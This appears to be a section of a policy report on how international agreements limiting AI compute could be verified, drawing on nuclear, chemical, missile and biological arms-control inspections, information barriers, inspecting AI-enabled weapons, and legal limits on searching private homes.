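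When inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, they tested rivers and lakes, wiped surfaces for traces of nuclear material and drove around with radiation detectors, the IAEA reported. They found no revived weapons programme. The US government, which doubted this finding most, was not persuaded, and the United States invaded in March 2003. That September, Iraqi scientists confirmed that there had been nothing left to revive, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

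Uranium leaves particles that nuclear inspectors can find after the material is gone. The IAEA found such particles at three sites that Iran had not declared and had tried to clean, and concluded that the sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. An accelerator leaves no such particles, so if someone removes it before an inspection, the inspector may find an empty socket, some unexplained capacitors, or nothing.

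A state can also stop cooperating. In February 2026, after attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 even about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

#### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

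The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The convention's executive council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, and can protect secrets by covering equipment and switching off computers. These rules suit a search for chemicals, which leave residues. In a search for AI accelerators, they would give a violator more than four days to remove an accelerator and would then let it cover the computer that had contained it.

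In the convention's first two decades, nobody requested such an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why the United States chose missile strikes in 2018 instead, although it had specific intelligence about Syrian facilities. Requesting an inspection that finds nothing could embarrass the accuser and expose its sources, which may explain some of the reluctance.

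By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile in the world, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. But in August 2025, 12 years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, experts who had worked on the fallen Assad government's weapons programme revealed the location of items that Syria had never declared. The OPCW (2026), which enforces the convention, judged that some of these might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors under an AI agreement might likewise learn more about a chip whose capabilities were understated from one of its designers than from laboratory tests.

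#### Missile checks under the INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The banned Soviet SS-20 could be mistaken for the SS-25, which was allowed, because both had the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this physical problem with the difficulty of confirming how an AI model will behave.

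Inspectors could check electronics for a feature that an accelerator would change, such as the total area of a board's chips, if the parties agreed on that feature in advance. American inspectors used a similar approach to distinguish Soviet SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. They stayed at the gate of the factory in Votkinsk, where they measured departing vehicles and X-rayed the part of a missile's canister where the two types differed. They could also have a few canisters opened each year. At former SS-20 bases they measured neutrons, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's one.

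Both sides worried that the inspections would expose other weapons, so the treaty allowed them for only 13 years. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew in 2019. By then there had been no inspections for 18 years, and each side could rely only on its own intelligence.

#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and other countries learned its true size mainly from defectors. Harack and colleagues explain that the treaty lacked inspections because effective ones would have exposed civilian companies' trade secrets, and because the great powers doubted that cheating would seriously threaten them. Daley also cites disputes over export controls and defensive research. Governments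 may similarly accept weak checks on small accelerators if they think the compute involved is unimportant.

### Inspecting without learning too much

An information barrier is an instrument that makes a detailed measurement but shows the inspector only the answer to an agreed question, often as a red or green light. Chemical weapons inspectors already use analysis equipment with a similar mode, which reports only chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototype barriers for checking nuclear warheads from 1996, and Britain and Norway later built one together. No treaty has yet used them to check warheads.

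For the industrial controllers, a sealed box could photograph a die in infrared and show a red light if it found an array of multipliers larger than 0.4 square millimetres, about the size of the accelerator in a Myriad X. Nobody appears to have built such a box. If the inspector could change the size threshold between tests, he could halve the range of possible sizes each time and, after ten tests, know the array's size to within about a thousandth of the original range. The parties would therefore have to fix the threshold and limit the number of tests.

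#### Comparison with a sealed reference

Another method tests whether two objects are the same without showing what either looks like. Harack and colleagues cite a system of this kind for warheads, which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested in 2016. A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto a grid of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that is the reverse of the image a genuine warhead would produce. If T is the number of neutrons that reach a detector, its final count is

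total = (N − T for the reference) + T for the tested object

If the objects match, every detector ends up near the same number, N, and the inspector sees a blank image. If they differ, part of the image stands out. The host could try to hide a difference by loading the detectors falsely, so the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the reference and which on the object under test. A false load would then show up on the reference about half the time.

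Philippe and colleagues demonstrated this in a laboratory with arrangements of metal cubes. An X-ray version could in principle compare controllers, but the image would also show ordinary changes of parts. As with other comparisons, inspectors would need to choose the reference themselves and have someone they trust take apart an identical unit.

#### Neutral laboratories

A neutral laboratory could do that teardown and report only whether it found an undeclared accelerator. Chemical weapons inspectors send samples to at least two approved laboratories, usually with harmless control samples mixed in to catch errors. The IAEA has its own laboratory in Austria and a network of others. No comparable international network exists for chips. The laboratory's staff would see all the device's secrets, so each side would have to trust them or watch them work.

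#### Random choice between instruments

The inspectors may also fear that the host rigged the instrument to always show a pass, and the host may fear that it stores what it measures. The inspectors can't take a used instrument home to check it, because it may still contain secrets. The host can instead supply ten copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged only one, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspectors use it and take home only clean copies. If the host rigged more, they will take home at least one rigged copy. Teams have practised versions of this in warhead-monitoring exercises.

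This works only if dismantling an instrument would reveal that it had been rigged, but its own chips could contain trojans. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a radiation detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. It has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. It can count neutrons but would be far too slow to recognize circuits. If a neural network needed 10,000 multiplications per pixel, the 6502 would take about three years to examine one die of 100 square millimetres at a resolution of 1 micrometre.

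Daley wants the inspected party to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. He cites research that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

### Weapons and other mobile devices that run AI

Drones and autonomous weapons are especially hard to verify because their owners keep almost every detail secret and can change the software after an inspection. Harack and colleagues consider four ways a state could prove that such devices follow rules.

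The state could prove that the AI controls only part of the device. A neutral expert would study the hardware design, confirm that the AI has no connection to the trigger, and somehow repeat the check across every device of that type. The state could rewire a weapon later, though a repeat inspection, a whistleblower or captured wreckage might reveal the change. It could also let an AI elsewhere send the command to fire. That weapon would depend on a communication link, which an enemy might jam, so the rule would still limit what the weapon could do.

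The state could instead prove that the device lacks the computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity for full autonomy. Hardware inspection is most useful for this approach, but the limits would have to be very low. DJI's Phantom 4 drone used a chip that drew a watt or two to follow people, while its battery supplied an average of about 174 watts in flight. At 10 trillion operations per joule, that much power would be enough for almost 0.9 H100-equivalents, so an inspector could not rule out autonomy from the power supply. The inspector would have to examine the chips inside the weapon, which the owner is unlikely to allow.

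A third approach is to prove that an AI model follows the rules and that the device contains only that model. The hardware could report a fingerprint of the model, or run only with a licence for the model. Harack and colleagues also describe a chip permanently paired with one encrypted model. This would prevent anyone from copying or replacing the model, but also from updating it, which armed forces often need to do. Harack and colleagues consider all of these ideas speculative, but think the fingerprint version might be possible after several years of focused work.

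Finally, the state could prove that it used the device lawfully. A chip could enforce simple rules, as consumer GPS receivers do when they stop working above certain speeds or altitudes, but few armies would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. A less drastic option is for each device to record what it does and immediately send out a hash of the record. The state could keep the record secret for months or years, but the hash would reveal any later change to it. Logging requires no speculative technology, though long missions could produce more data than a device can store. Someone would also have to turn the laws of war into tests that a computer or a neutral panel could apply.

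Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" degree today and a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. They consider the first two approaches technically possible but doubt that states would tolerate the inspections, since an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to counter it. The ratings are based on specialists' judgement rather than trials, and they apply to militaries, the most secretive owners. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches may work for civilian devices. A delivery company, for example, has fewer reasons than an army to refuse an inspection of its drones.

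### Searching homes and private property

Inspectors may also need to inspect devices owned by people who have nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that methods discreet enough for armies to accept would usually protect personal information too. Even if they do, inspectors would still need a legal right to enter a home or take a phone.

A treaty doesn't automatically give inspectors the right to check devices chosen at random. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the greatest possible access but allows for a country's constitutional limits on searches, and in the United States inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses. A warrant normally requires a reason to suspect the particular place, and random selection doesn't provide one. In a partial exception, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1967 that housing inspectors could get warrants for a whole area without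 suspecting any particular home, if they followed reasonable standards. A court might accept a fair lottery as such a standard, although checking for unsafe wiring is easier to justify than looking for an AI accelerator in a router.

Measuring a home from the street may raise the same legal problem as entering it. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house to look for cannabis-growing lamps. The same reasoning would probably apply to a radio receiver that detects neural networks through a wall. In 2018 a US appeals court held that a city utility was also conducting a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city was not looking for crimes. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the home and private life, and governments must show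 that any interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

Goods are much easier to inspect before they reach a home. Customs officers can generally open commercial cargo without a warrant, and inspectors can buy devices in shops. To sample phones already in use, inspectors could offer randomly chosen owners a new phone in exchange for their current one. At $1,000 each, a sample of 299 would cost about $300,000. Owners could erase their photos and messages first, since an inspector looking for an added accelerator needs only the hardware and its firmware.

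But erasing a phone would destroy much of the evidence of pooling, because that evidence is in the phone's software and its record of network traffic. Searching millions of phones for it would be extremely intrusive. If a manufacturer used its updates to pool customers' phones, inspectors would do better to examine the update and the servers that distribute it, which would require access to one company instead of millions of homes. The company would still have its own secrets to protect.
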